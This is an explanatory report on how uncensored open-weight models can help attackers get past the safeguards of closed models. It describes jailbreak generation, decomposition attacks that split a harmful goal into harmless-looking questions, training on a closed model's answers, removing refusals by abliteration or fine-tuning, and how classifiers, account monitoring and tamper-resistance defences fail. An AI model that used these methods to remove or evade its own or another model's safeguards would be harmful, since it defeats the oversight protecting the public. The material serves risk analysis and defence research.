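# Uncensored open-weight AI models as aids to attacks on the safeguards of closed models

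## What an uncensored model can add to an attack on a closed one

Some developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, publish the model itself as files that anyone can download, run and alter. These are called open-weight models. Other developers keep the files on their own servers and let customers send messages to the model, which makes it a closed model. Developers of both kinds usually train their models to decline harmful requests, which is called refusal training. Anyone who has an open-weight model's files can undo this training with modest effort. The result is an uncensored model, which answers more or less whatever its owner asks.

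The most capable models are closed, and their developers protect them with safeguards. An attacker who wants help from one may well have an uncensored model too, and it isn't obvious how much that model adds. It might help the attacker get past the safeguards, but it might also be good enough to provide the help itself, which would make the attack unnecessary.

### Holding the weights

A model's weights are the numbers, often many billions of them, that determine how it turns an input into an output. They are set during training. The model's tendency to refuse requests and its ability to conjugate French verbs both depend on these weights, so a person who can edit them can change either.

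A customer of a closed service has no such power. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes several closed arrangements: some companies offer only a chat application, others accept requests from customers' own software, and some let customers train the model further. The weights always stay with the developer, who can log what comes in, filter what goes out and repair the model for everybody at once. A developer who publishes the weights loses this control permanently. A hosting site can delete its own copy but not the copies people have already made, and users can keep the old version after a repaired one is released. Uncensored versions are also not hard to find. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, reported that the model-sharing platform Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models with tags such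 as "uncensored" in July 2026.

An attacker can also practise in private by running an open-weight model on their own machine, where they can ask it thousands of questions without its developer keeping a record. Bengio and colleagues point out that attackers may use open-weight models to look for weaknesses that similar closed models share, which is harder to do on the closed models themselves because their developers are watching.

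### The layers around a closed model

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes three layers of protection for a model with unusually strong hacking abilities: refusals trained into the model, classifiers around it, and detection after the fact, with action against the people responsible.

Refusal training is the innermost layer, and it makes a model likely but not certain to refuse. On OpenAI's own set of cybersecurity jailbreaks (inputs meant to make a model do what its safeguards should prevent), the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59% of requests and Astra refused 91.5%, which still leaves about one in twelve for the other layers to catch.

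Attacks that get through must also pass safeguard classifiers, separate models that screen the main model's inputs or outputs. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) describes two sets of classifiers the company used when it first deployed such protections against weapons-related misuse. One set runs during the conversation and can block an answer, so it must be fast and use little compute. A more powerful set checks stored conversations afterwards. This is too late to block the answer, but it can expose a new jailbreak, and Anthropic says it can often adjust the live classifiers within one to ten days.

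The outermost layer of safeguards applies to accounts. Through stateful monitoring, the developer judges a user by the accumulated record of their requests and not by each request alone. OpenAI applies stricter limits to accounts that it rates as higher risk, and a developer that is sure enough can ban the user. The weak point is identity, because a banned user can return under another account. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes a network of resellers that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at the same time and replaced those that Anthropic banned. But *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) points to the cost of new accounts and payment methods, and to the chance that switching accounts itself produces a pattern that the developer can spot.

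### An attacker with two models

Suppose a bakery runs an assistant built on a strong closed model. The assistant has expert knowledge of baking and will discuss flour, ovens and spices with anyone, but the bakery has forbidden it to explain how to make the house ginger biscuit. A rival wants a recipe for a biscuit that tasters can't tell from the original. The rival has an ordinary customer account with the assistant and, on its own computer, an uncensored model that will discuss the biscuit freely but gives poor advice about it.

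*Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024) gives a formal threat model, meaning a precise statement of what the attacker has and wants, for combining a skilled model that refuses with a willing model that lacks the skill. The attacker has a set of models *M*. At turn *n*, the attacker uses the transcript so far to choose a model *m*ₙ from the set and a prompt *x*ₙ, and receives the output *o*ₙ = *m*ₙ(*x*ₙ). A test *r* gives 1 if an output is the harmful thing the attacker wanted and 0 otherwise. The attacker wins if *r*(*o*ₙ) = 1 within *N* turns and loses otherwise. The attacker can win without the guarded model ever producing anything harmful. If *M* contains only one model, the threat model reduces to ordinary misuse of that model, so any advantage from the combination has to come from differences between the models.

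Jones and colleagues acknowledge that the definition counts an attack as successful even when the attacker didn't need a model's help. A master baker, for example, could write out the recipe and have any model copy it. The threat model is therefore only meaningful if the attacker can't do the job unaided. They see two natural cases of this, one where the attack has to run automatically, without a person thinking it through each time, and one where the models are better at the task than any person available.

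In one of their experiments the task was to write a program with a deliberate security flaw in it. Claude 3 Opus, the guarded model, would not. Llama 2 70B, an open-weight model, complied but usually wrote programs that failed. Neither got above about 3% alone. When Opus wrote a sound program and Llama then added the flaw, the rate was 43%. (Llama still had its refusal training here and was merely willing to go along with these requests, so it stands in for an uncensored model without quite being one.)

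The size of the strong model's lead matters a good deal. Bengio and colleagues put the lead at less than a year on prominent benchmarks as of February 2026. But Brown and colleagues argue that the closed service could be worth attacking even with no lead. Their example is an attacker who has an exact copy of the weights but can run it at only one token (roughly, a word or part of one) per second, while the developer can run it at a hundred. The developer may also have connected the model to search tools or private data that the attacker can't otherwise access.

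### Four uses for the uncensored model

The rival's most direct option is to have the uncensored model write jailbreaks. In this role it is the attacker model, and the assistant is the target model. The attacker model drafts a message meant to get the recipe out of the assistant, reads the refusal, drafts another, and continues all night. It needs no skill in baking, because the recipe would come entirely from the assistant. It supplies labour that a second closed model might refuse to provide, and that closed model's developer could log the request. But every message has to pass all three layers, and each failure adds to the account's record.

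A decomposition attack avoids asking the closed model directly for information it would refuse to give. Brown and colleagues break the attack into three steps. First, the uncensored model, acting as the orchestrator, splits the task into questions that look harmless. To work out a secret biscuit recipe, for example, it might ask what makes a biscuit snap instead of bend, how treacle changes the browning, and how much ginger butter can carry. The closed model then answers each question honestly, since any customer might ask it. Finally, the orchestrator combines the answers where nobody else can see them. No jailbreak takes place, and a classifier that screens one message at a time has very little to detect. Only the account's history might reveal the attack. This requires much more skill from the uncensored model than writing jailbreaks does, because it has to ask useful questions and combine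 the answers correctly.

An attacker can also train the uncensored model on thousands of the closed model's answers to permitted questions, hoping that the skill carries over to forbidden ones. Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs*, tried this in a hazardous area of chemistry. Using only answers on harmless topics, they closed about 40% of the capability gap between an open-weight model and an unrestricted closed one. Unlike in decomposition, the open-weight model works alone once it has been trained, so banning the attacker's account can stop the attack only while the answers are still being collected.

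Finally, the rival's own model may be good enough to replace the assistant, in which case the rival never sends the bakery a message. This is hardly an attack on a closed model, but it sets the baseline for judging the other uses. Some people also conclude from it that guarding closed models achieves little, which is a separate dispute.

### Attack success rate and uplift

Most experiments on jailbreaks report an attack success rate, which is the share of harmful test requests for which the attack obtains a compliant answer within a stated number of attempts. The rate depends heavily on that number. If each attempt has a 10% chance of success, the same attack on the same model will have a reported rate of 10% with one attempt per request and 88% with twenty independent attempts. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, show that rates also vary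 with the choice of requests and with the judge, the person or program that decides what counts as success. They conclude that many published comparisons use rates that are not comparable.

Judges can be too lenient. When Kaunismaa and colleagues planted realistic mistakes in good answers, a scoring method based on technical keywords marked the answer down for only about a tenth of the mistakes. Such a method would pass a recipe that listed the right ingredients but set the oven far too hot. The researchers' own method, which compares answers step by step, caught about half of the mistakes.

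Uplift is a different quantity: what an attacker can do with a given model beyond what they could do without it. Brown and colleagues write the uplift from a strong guarded model on a set of tasks *T* as

Δ(*T*) = *r*_attack(*T*) − *r*_weak(*T*),

where *r*_attack is the share of tasks that the attack on the strong model completes correctly and *r*_weak is the share that the weak, willing model completes when the attacker just asks it. Here are some invented numbers for the rival, who tries 100 recipes of each kind.

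| Recipes | Assistant complies | Correct, through the attack | Correct, own model alone | Uplift from the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary biscuits | 90 | 80 | 80 | 0 points |
| Difficult biscuits | 40 | 35 | 5 | 30 points |

On ordinary biscuits the attack looks devastating, with a success rate of 90%, and the rival has gained nothing by it. On difficult ones the success rate is less than half as high, and this is where the guards were protecting something. (The subtraction is a little crude. If the two routes fail on different recipes, a rival who can taste the results could use both and end up ahead of either.)

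The security-flaw experiment by Jones and colleagues shows the same thing with real numbers. Claude 3 Opus scored 50% when combined with Mistral 7B, another open-weight model, and 43% when combined with Llama. But Mistral alone scored 24% and Llama alone only 2%, so Opus added about 25 points to Mistral's score and 41 to Llama's. The smaller Claude 3 Haiku, combined with the open-weight Mixtral 8x7B, scored 24%, while Mixtral alone scored 25%.

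Subtracting Opus's score from the combined score instead shows what the open-weight model added for an attacker who already had access to Opus. Opus alone scored zero, even when it was given the task in pieces, so Mistral added 50 points and Llama added 43. The first subtraction bears on how much danger the closed model adds, while this one bears on how much an uncensored model helps someone attacking the closed model's safeguards. A claim about "uplift" could mean either if it doesn't name its baseline.

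Many standard tests can't show uplift from a closed model because the tasks are too easy. Brown and colleagues found that most models, including fairly weak ones, scored above 80% on the chemical, biological and cybercrime parts of one widely used test set after a simple jailbreak. They built a harder set, keeping only questions that weak models got wrong, guarded models refused, and strong models without guards could answer. About 1% of the candidates met all three criteria, leaving 50 questions in biology. This is the right way to isolate uplift, but it also guarantees room for uplift to appear, so a large effect on these questions is little evidence of how often real attackers face similar problems.

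A successful jailbreak can also get a less detailed answer than the model is capable of giving. In a public challenge against an early version of Anthropic's classifiers, the passing answers to seven of the eight questions contained less of the expected detail than an unrestricted model's answers. Some of that gap probably arose because contestants tended to move on as soon as an answer passed.

### What the different kinds of evidence can establish

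An experiment can show that two particular models together do what neither does alone within a fixed number of attempts, but it can't show that people outside a laboratory combine models this way.

Most observations of real attacks come from the developers of closed models, who see only their own side of the traffic. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) says that the company was increasingly disrupting attackers who appeared to use several models, and the 2026 follow-up of the same title says that attackers may use different models at different stages of their work. Neither passage says that the other models were uncensored, and OpenAI often could not tell, because a model running on the attacker's own computer sends it no logs. Training on a closed model's answers has left clearer traces. Anthropic counted over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, which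 it attributed to three rival AI laboratories. This shows that collection on such a scale can get past account bans for a time, but it is not evidence that owners of uncensored models are doing it.

If someone spreads a purpose over fifty harmless questions, a filter that considers each question separately cannot recover that purpose, however good the filter is. We can establish this by argument alone, but we need data to determine whether the fifty answers together are good enough to serve the purpose.

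## Experiments on removing refusals from open-weight models

An uncensored model's usefulness to an attacker depends on how capable it remains after its refusals are removed. Writing jailbreaks mostly takes a willing model, but running a decomposition attack or replacing the closed model altogether takes a capable one. The experiments mostly find that removing refusals does not make models much less capable. If it did, most of the worry about uncensored models would go away. Researchers have, however, studied short answers much more closely than long pieces of work.

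### Why researchers call refusal training shallow

A model learns most of what it knows early in training, from enormous amounts of text. Refusal training comes later and changes which questions the model answers much more than it changes what the model knows, so researchers call it shallow. The CTC Sentinel (2026), a journal on terrorism, distinguishes between whether a model has dangerous knowledge and whether it will share that knowledge with a would-be terrorist.

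In *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025) tested open-weight models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families, the largest with 405 billion weights, before and after removing their refusals. They measured willingness to help by asking each model open-ended dangerous questions and counting the answers that complied. To measure knowledge separately, they used a multiple-choice test of harmless questions on related subjects and recorded the choice the model rated most likely, so even a model inclined to refuse gave a usable answer. The original Llama models typically complied with fewer than 5% of the dangerous requests about biology and the altered ones with up to 95%, while scores on the knowledge test hardly changed.

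Multiplying a model's knowledge score by the share of requests it complies with gives a rough estimate of how much dangerous help it will supply. The knowledge score rose from about 55% for the smallest Llama model to about 85% for the largest, while nearly all the original models refused almost everything, so the gap between the original and altered versions widened with size. A developer who tests only the refusing version of a large model therefore learns little about how much dangerous help other people will get from it. The estimate is crude because guessing earns 25% on a test with four choices, so a model that knew nothing and agreed to everything would still score about 0.25. Dombrowski and colleagues add that models may do worse on real dangerous questions than on the harmless stand-ins.

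### One direction, or several

A language model's internal activity at each point in a text is a long list of numbers, which can be treated as a position in a space with thousands of dimensions. Some directions in that space correspond to recognisable features, such as the text's sentiment or language. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) found that refusal in each of 13 open-weight chat models largely depended on one direction. Models that had refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests began to comply when the researchers suppressed activity along that direction. Adding activity along it made the models refuse harmless requests too, and one declined to list the benefits of yoga because, it said, yoga could be dangerous.

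The experiment also produced refusals on demand, which is better evidence that the direction controls refusals than suppression alone. Suppressing the direction might have stopped refusals only by damaging something they depend on.

Arditi and colleagues could also make the change permanent by editing the weights, with no further training. They estimated that this kind of edit, now known as abliteration, would cost less than $5 in computing for a model with 70 billion weights. The edit left many refusals in place on some models. On one standard set of harmful requests, its success rate for Llama 2 models ranged from 4% to 80%, depending on the model's size and whether the developer's system prompt was included. Arditi and colleagues describe their work as closer to an existence proof than a careful study of the direction, which might represent "harm" or "danger" rather than refusal itself.

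Later work found that more than one direction can control refusal. Wollschläger and colleagues (2025), as summarised in *Minionese* (2026), identified families of such directions. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compares 11 sets of refusals and reports that refusals on safety grounds and refusals for lack of ability lie along different directions. But pushing a model along any of these directions produced much the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. Young (2026) reviews several such studies in *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* and points out that refusal may therefore have a complicated structure and still be removable with a simple edit.

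Zhao and colleagues (2025), also summarised in *Minionese*, found that models represent the harmfulness of a request separately from the decision to refuse it. A model can therefore comply while its internal activity still marks the request as harmful. This fits the idea that removing refusals changes a model's response but not the understanding behind it.

### The falling price of removal

Before abliteration, people removed refusals by fine-tuning, which means training a model further on a small set of examples. Toh and Jain (2026) recount the early results in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*. Qi and colleagues found that a few harmful examples weakened a model's refusals, and that harmless examples could weaken them unintentionally. Yang and colleagues needed about a hundred examples to remove refusals. Lermen and colleagues undid the refusal training of the 70-billion-weight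 Llama 2 chat model for less than $200 of computing, and Gade and colleagues did the same to the 13-billion version.

The number of examples has stayed small as models have grown. Dombrowski and colleagues used 51, even on the 405-billion-weight Llama model. Abliteration needs no examples of harmful answers and costs $5 for a 70-billion-weight model, compared with $200 for the earlier fine-tuning. These figures exclude a skilled person's time, but one such person can produce a model for everyone to use. *Fool's Gold* (Russinovich, 2026) observes that abliterated versions of nearly every popular model appear within days of its release, and most people who want an uncensored model can download one of the thousands in circulation.

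In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tried nine forms of tampering, most of them types of fine-tuning, on 21 open-weight models with up to 8 billion weights. They tested 40 variations of each attack on each model and kept the one that made the model most harmful without lowering its score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning by more than a tenth. They measured harm on a scale from 0 to 1, with higher scores for answers that were more compliant, specific and convincing. On every model, at least one attack pushed the score above 0.74. In smaller trials, models with 32 and 70 billion weights reached scores of 0.86 to 0.93, so size gave no evident protection.

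Without the limit on lost ability, the search produced a version of Qwen3-8B that scored as very harmful, but its score on the knowledge test had fallen from 59% to 18%. Such a model agrees to any request but is of little use. The harm scale can also give a high score to an answer that is convincing but wrong.

### Refusals that survive

The developer of a newer removal method reported that older methods were increasingly failing on recent models. Young tested this claim on five pairs of models, each an older and a newer release from the same family. Young edited every model in several ways, put 972 harmful requests to each version, and had another model judge which responses were refusals. The table gives the share of requests refused before editing and after the most effective of Young's main edits.

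| Pair | Older release, before → after | Newer release, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, about 30 billion weights | 77% → 4% | 90% → 14% |
| Gemma | 88% → 27% | 89% → 1% |
| OLMo | 83% → 4% | 84% → 11% |
| Mistral Small | 56% → 4% | 74% → 4% |
| Qwen, 4 to 7 billion weights | 72% → 5% | 89% → 18% |

The newer Qwen and OLMo models kept more of their refusals than the older ones, but the newer Gemma kept almost none. Results varied even more between individual methods. One left the newer Gemma refusing 90% of requests, slightly more than before the edit, while another cut its refusal rate to below 1%.

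Even the resistance in the right-hand column is partly due to how long Young searched. Other people had already published abliterated versions of some of these models. Their version of the larger new Qwen refused 1.4% of the requests, compared with 14% for Young's best. For the newer OLMo, the figures were 0.7% and 11%. Small differences between releases also mean little, because repeating the search on the two smallest models typically changed the refusal rate by 9 percentage points, and once by 25.

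A response that isn't a refusal also doesn't always give an attacker something harmful. A second judge classified about three-quarters of the non-refusals from the four larger pairs as harmful. The rest presumably included evasions and answers that missed the point.

### What removal costs in ability

Abliteration usually has little effect on a model's scores on standard tests. Across 42 edited models, Young found average changes on five benchmarks that ranged from a loss of 4.2 points to a gain of 0.9. In the largest model of each family that Arditi and colleagues tested, scores for knowledge, reasoning and arithmetic changed by at most 1.5 points in either direction. Scores on a test of truthfulness fell by 1 to 3.5 points in all of these models, perhaps because the test covers conspiracy theories and stereotypes, subjects on which models often limit their answers.

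Fine-tuning does more damage than abliteration, at least when done without special care. Dombrowski and colleagues had another model rate answers to harmless trivia questions and found that fine-tuned versions typically scored 10 to 30 points below the originals, with smaller losses in larger models. Abliterated versions scored about the same as the originals. The multiple-choice test had shown no such difference, because picking the right letter is easier than writing a good answer. Hossain and colleagues kept losses small by searching for the best variation of each attack, but their limit on losses also relied on a multiple-choice test, so their fine-tuned models may have lost some quality that the test missed.

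An edit can also damage one skill far more severely than the average score shows. On the newer Gemma model, Young tried a more thorough version of one edit, which lowered refusals by another 20 points. The model's average ability fell by 21 points, and its score on one programming test fell by 53. An attacker who wants help with code would probably do better to accept a few refusals.

The effect on long tasks is less certain. Young (2025), in *Comparative Analysis of LLM Abliteration Methods*, found that solving mathematical word problems was the most sensitive of the abilities tested. Scores changed by between +1.5 and -18.8 points, depending on the model and the method. These problems take several steps, and an early mistake can spoil every step that depends on it. The risk is greater in longer tasks. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time will complete fifty steps without a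 mistake about 60% of the time, but only 36% of the time if its accuracy per step falls to 98%. These estimates are too low for a model that can notice and correct its own mistakes, but they show how a loss too small to register on a short test could matter in a long task.

Experiments on abliteration have mostly tested much less demanding tasks than orchestrating an attack. In Young's 2026 study, about two-thirds of the compliant answers were cut off at 512 tokens, or a few hundred words, so the judge often saw only the opening. These results don't show how well an abliterated model would perform as an orchestrator.

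Removing refusals also can't give a model skills it lacks. Young cites an experiment in which abliteration raised a model's rate of unsafe compliance from 0.10 to 0.47, while its score on a set of security tasks rose only from 0.46 to 0.50. Lack of skill also limited Llama 2 70B in the security-flaw experiment by Jones and colleagues.

### Refusals built to last

Researchers have proposed dozens of defences against tampering, and several do well in their inventors' own tests. According to Young's review, abliteration reduced refusals by at most 10% in models with a defence that spreads the refusal over more of the answer, compared with 70% to 80% in undefended models. Another defence trains the model against a simulated version of the attack, and it cut the attack's success rate on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model from 53% to 10%.

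Defences designed to withstand fine-tuning have performed worse in independent tests. *Jailbreaking Open-Weight LLM Defenses Without Fine-tuning*, from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), tested them against abliteration and one other attack that an attacker could use instead of fine-tuning. Both take little compute and involve no training. On three sets of harmful requests, the attack success rate rose from under 10% to between 16% and 97%. A defence still offers some protection at 16%, but almost none at 97%.

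Full-strength fine-tuning also defeats most of these defences. Hossain and colleagues tested five published defended models and built others with seven defence methods, and none resisted the whole range of attacks while keeping its abilities. The best of the published models lowered the worst harm score by 0.12, but even before any attack it answered only about 18% of the knowledge questions correctly, against about 45% for the undefended model.

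Some defences did better against a deliberately weak attack that used little training and only 2% harmful data. After tuning, one of them cut the harm score on Qwen3-8B from 0.56 to 0.07. This could help a company that would otherwise damage a model's refusals by accident when fine-tuning it on customer records, but it won't stop someone who is trying to remove the refusals.

Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, find a similar difference between the results reported by a defence's inventors and those of outsiders. Inventors often report that a defence survives thousands or tens of thousands of steps of hostile fine-tuning, where a step is one small update to the weights. When other researchers attack the same kinds of defence, the best survive several hundred steps. Even thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost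 tens of dollars. The developer must choose a defence before release, while attackers can keep trying new methods against the same files for years.

### Wrong answers as a defence

Russinovich, who works at Microsoft, assumes that the attacker will succeed in removing the refusals, and tries to make the resulting model useless to them. The defended model refuses hazardous requests as usual. If someone abliterates it, it answers them fluently and confidently but often gets something essential wrong, such as the amount of an ingredient.

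A preliminary experiment tested whether a model can be trained to show a behaviour only after abliteration removes its refusals. Russinovich trained Qwen3-14B to produce a harmless marker phrase only when abliteration was simulated. The model then produced the phrase in 0.55% of its answers before actual abliteration and 99.98% after. With ordinary training, the rates were 78% before and 0.14% after.

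Russinovich then trained eight models to give false answers to hazardous requests in chemistry and biology, and seven met the criteria set in advance. After Russinovich abliterated these seven to remove their refusals, another model judged that 51% to 90% of their answers to new requests contained a fatal flaw, meaning an error that makes the procedure fail. These rates were 27 to 84 percentage points higher than for versions of the same models without this training. For the eighth model, Qwen3.5-9B, the rate was 20%, compared with 14% without the training.

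An attacker would have trouble spotting the flaws. A widely used automatic grader scored the defended and undefended models fairly similarly in most comparisons. A classifier that checks only for compliance counts nearly every attack on a defended model as a success, so the defence would appear to do nothing if judged by attack success rate alone.

The amount an attacker can recover varies widely. By comparing 64 answers to each request, Russinovich could reconstruct a fully usable procedure for 8% of requests on Qwen3-14B and 63% on Qwen3.5-27B, though each figure is based on only 24 requests. Using GPT-4.1, a closed model, to choose the most credible of four answers from Qwen3-14B helped little, because its choice was free of fatal flaws at most 18% of the time. On an earlier defended version of a much larger model, the same method recovered about half as much as it did without the defence.

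Outside information has a larger effect. Further training on another model's unchecked answers reduced the share of fatally flawed answers from Qwen3-14B from 83% to 30%. Russinovich's main claims exclude attackers with an independent source of correct hazardous information, which would include an attacker who can get it from a closed model.

The defence doesn't protect the intact model against ordinary jailbreaks, and it is useless if the developer has already published an undefended version. It could also hurt people who download a modified copy without knowing what is in it. An audit found that the errors might make the procedure more dangerous in 6.9% of the defended model's outputs, compared with 1.3% of the outputs that an undefended model got wrong on its own. The method is promising as an experiment so far, but Russinovich doesn't present it as ready for release.

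### Leaving dangerous material out of training

All these defences leave the dangerous knowledge somewhere in the weights. A developer can instead filter the training data so that the model never learns it. Removing refusals lets a model use what it learned in training, but can't add what was filtered out. The attacker has to train the model on the missing information or supply it during use, and either way must already have that information.

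Casper and colleagues report that filtering training data has substantially reduced models' knowledge of dangerous biology. One method used less than 1% of the computing needed to train the model, though it also removed many harmless documents. Some filtered models have resisted thousands of steps of fine-tuning, whereas defences added after training have resisted several hundred. The evidence suggests that filtering works better for whole fields of science or engineering than for niche topics. It does not give models lasting tendencies, such as refusing harmful requests. One attempt at filtering, on OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss, was ineffective.

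Hacking is a difficult case because attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge, and Casper and colleagues count it among the open questions. A model that is good at programming can presumably work out a fair amount about how to break programs, even if its developer has removed all material on cyberattacks from its training data. If, to use invented numbers, this filtering lowered a new model's score on a hacking test from 90% to 80%, its failure rate would double, which is a real reduction in ability. But if the developer's previous model had scored 30%, the filtered model would still keep more than four-fifths of the new model's improvement. These scores also wouldn't measure tamper resistance, or how hard it would be for someone to train the missing skill back in.

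Filtering training data is even less effective when the model can look things up. Casper and colleagues describe a model that had no training on biological threats but could answer questions about them when given a relevant textbook or scientific paper. It is unknown whether such a model would manage a complex task as well as one trained on the subject. But an attacker with a filtered model may not need to retrain it if a closed model can be induced to supply the missing information.

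## Observed supply and use of uncensored models

Thousands of uncensored models are available. Their quality and uses are harder to establish, because only the owner sees what happens on a private computer.

### Counting uncensored models

Published counts of uncensored models range from about 3,500 to more than 12,000, mostly because researchers count different things. Stokel-Walker's figure of more than 6,500 for July 2026 covers Hugging Face models with tags such as "abliterated", so it depends on uploaders labelling their own work. Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026), a story by the US broadcaster NPR, reported over 6,000 abliterated models two months earlier, up from about 600 in 2024.

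Garcia, May and colleagues at the company 10a Labs give the most detailed count of uncensored models in *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026). They searched Hugging Face for several dozen words associated with such models, in English, Chinese and Japanese, and had GPT-5 sort the 17,727 repositories that came up. (A repository is a page that usually holds the files of one model.) GPT-5 rejected about 30% as irrelevant. Of the remaining 12,360, 3,471 were original uncensored models. Another 8,164 were compressed copies, which store the weights less precisely so that the model fits on an ordinary computer. The rest were blends of several models or collections of harmful training data. No person checked the sorting, so the error rate is unknown.

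*Learning From the Best* (2026) counted 2,669,509 public model repositories on Hugging Face at the end of February 2026, about when Garcia and colleagues stopped collecting data. Uncensored models and their copies made up a little under 0.5% of that total.

In *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) used a different method to identify 11,598 probably uncensored models. They mapped how 17,104 models descended from one another and what data each was trained on, then inferred which were uncensored from their links to other models and datasets. All 84 models in a random check were uncensored. But the list includes base models, which have had only the first stage of training and never learned to refuse. The most downloaded entry, Mistral-7B-v0.1, is a base model with over 19 million downloads. Many people download base models to build something ordinary, so that figure is a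 poor guide to the demand for uncensored models.

The label "uncensored" is mostly accurate. In *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, Sokhansanj (2025) found 8,608 repositories by keyword and tested 20 representative models with unsafe requests. These models complied with 80% of the requests on average, compared with 19% for unmodified models.

The supply has also grown quickly. Garcia and colleagues found about 89 new originals a month until November 2025 and about 338 a month afterwards. That November, someone released a tool that reduced abliteration to a single command, and more than half of the new originals in early 2026 were made with it. The tool probably wasn't the only cause, because the other new originals still come to roughly 150 a month, above the earlier rate, although some uploaders don't say which method they used.

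### What hosts remove

Hugging Face's content policy forbids models designed to disrupt systems, gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code. A model without refusals will try to write malicious code if asked, but its developer may not have designed it for that purpose. Lin and colleagues treat publishing uncensored models on Hugging Face as a breach of the policy. Stokel-Walker treats whether it is a breach as an open question, and quotes the developer of a popular removal tool, who says that removing refusals just turns a model into "an answering machine".

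In practice, Hugging Face seems to consider how people advertise a model, though not consistently. In early October 2026 it removed a version of the open-weight model GLM-5.3 whose creator had described it as abliterated for offensive hacking. In November the same creator still had another abliterated GLM-5.3 on the site, available to users who accepted certain conditions, and other people were still openly offering models for cyberattacks. Hugging Face didn't answer Stokel-Walker's questions about why it had removed one model and left the others. Lin and colleagues write that it intervenes only when users report a model.

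A ban on malware is easier to apply. Düzgün scanned all 3,273,389 public Hugging Face repositories in November 2026 and found five with malicious files (*GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, 2026). At least four of the five had "uncensored" or "abliterated" in their names, so they mainly endangered people looking for uncensored models. Hugging Face had disabled all five by 29 November, according to the German site KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026), but another host still offered an identical copy of one file.

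Copies make takedowns much less effective. Garcia and colleagues found an average of 2.4 compressed copies for each original, and most people who make copies do not remove refusals themselves. A third of the uncensored models that Lin and colleagues found on Hugging Face had also spread to five other platforms. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* describes the reverse, in which users uploaded image models to Hugging Face after another host had banned them.

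Garcia and colleagues found that three accounts made 52% of all the compressed copies. A host that acted against those accounts would affect far more of the supply than one that pursued the thousand or so people removing refusals. It would also affect many ordinary users, since uncensored models are only 6% of what one of those accounts publishes.

### How far open-weight models trail closed ones

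An uncensored model starts with the abilities of the open-weight model it was made from, so the best open-weight models give a rough idea of how capable an uncensored one can be. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) identifies when a publicly available closed model first matched each leading open-weight model's score on a general index of ability. On 3 December 2026, the leading open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, with a score of 337. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that score 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

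This kind of lag grows by a day every day until somebody publishes a better open-weight model. Kimi's lag was only 64 days when its weights came out in November. Raschka adds that developers may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, but an attacker can't ordinarily use those.

Other general measures give similar results. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) cites an average lag of about four months for open-weight models on an index by the research group Epoch AI, and estimates a lag of 4.4 months based on the length of the tasks that models can complete. That means closed models can complete tasks about 1.7 times as long as open-weight models can. Mozilla also found that this length was doubling every 3.9 months for open-weight models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. At those rates, open-weight models would catch up in about eleven months, though either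 rate could change.

The lag on hacking seems to be longer. Barry reports in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that GLM-5.3, the top open-weight model on Epoch's hacking index, scored as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. The UK's AI Security Institute measured a smaller lag in July 2026 for an earlier model, GLM-5.2. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts that lag at four months on 70 short tasks and almost seven months on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. Through most of 2025, the institute had measured lags of six to ten months.

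The difference between results on the short tasks and on the network attack matters to anyone who wants an open-weight model to run a long operation. But AISI gives the network result less weight because it has run fewer such tests and can't tell whether a model stalls from a lack of hacking skill or from difficulty staying on track through a long task.

A lag in months can also hide a large difference in what two models can do. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) compared GLM-5.2 with three closed models, after disabling the closed models' outer safeguards so that blocked answers wouldn't lower their scores. The table gives some results from its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), in per cent.

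| Test | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School competition mathematics | 98 | 96 | 99 | 95 |
| Graduate-level science questions | 91 | 91 | 96 | 93 |
| Fixing reported faults in software | 75 | 87 | 81 | 90 |
| Rewriting a program in another language | 42 | 61 | 78 | 80 |
| Turning known browser flaws into attacks | 21 | 38 | 41 | 57 |

GLM-5.2 matches the closed models on the tests at the top of the table and is far behind them on those at the bottom. This pattern is partly due to the tests themselves, because scores can't differ much when every model gets above 90%. The program-rewriting task may also be a fairer comparison than the fault-fixing task, because CAISI has never published it, so no developer could have trained a model on the answers.

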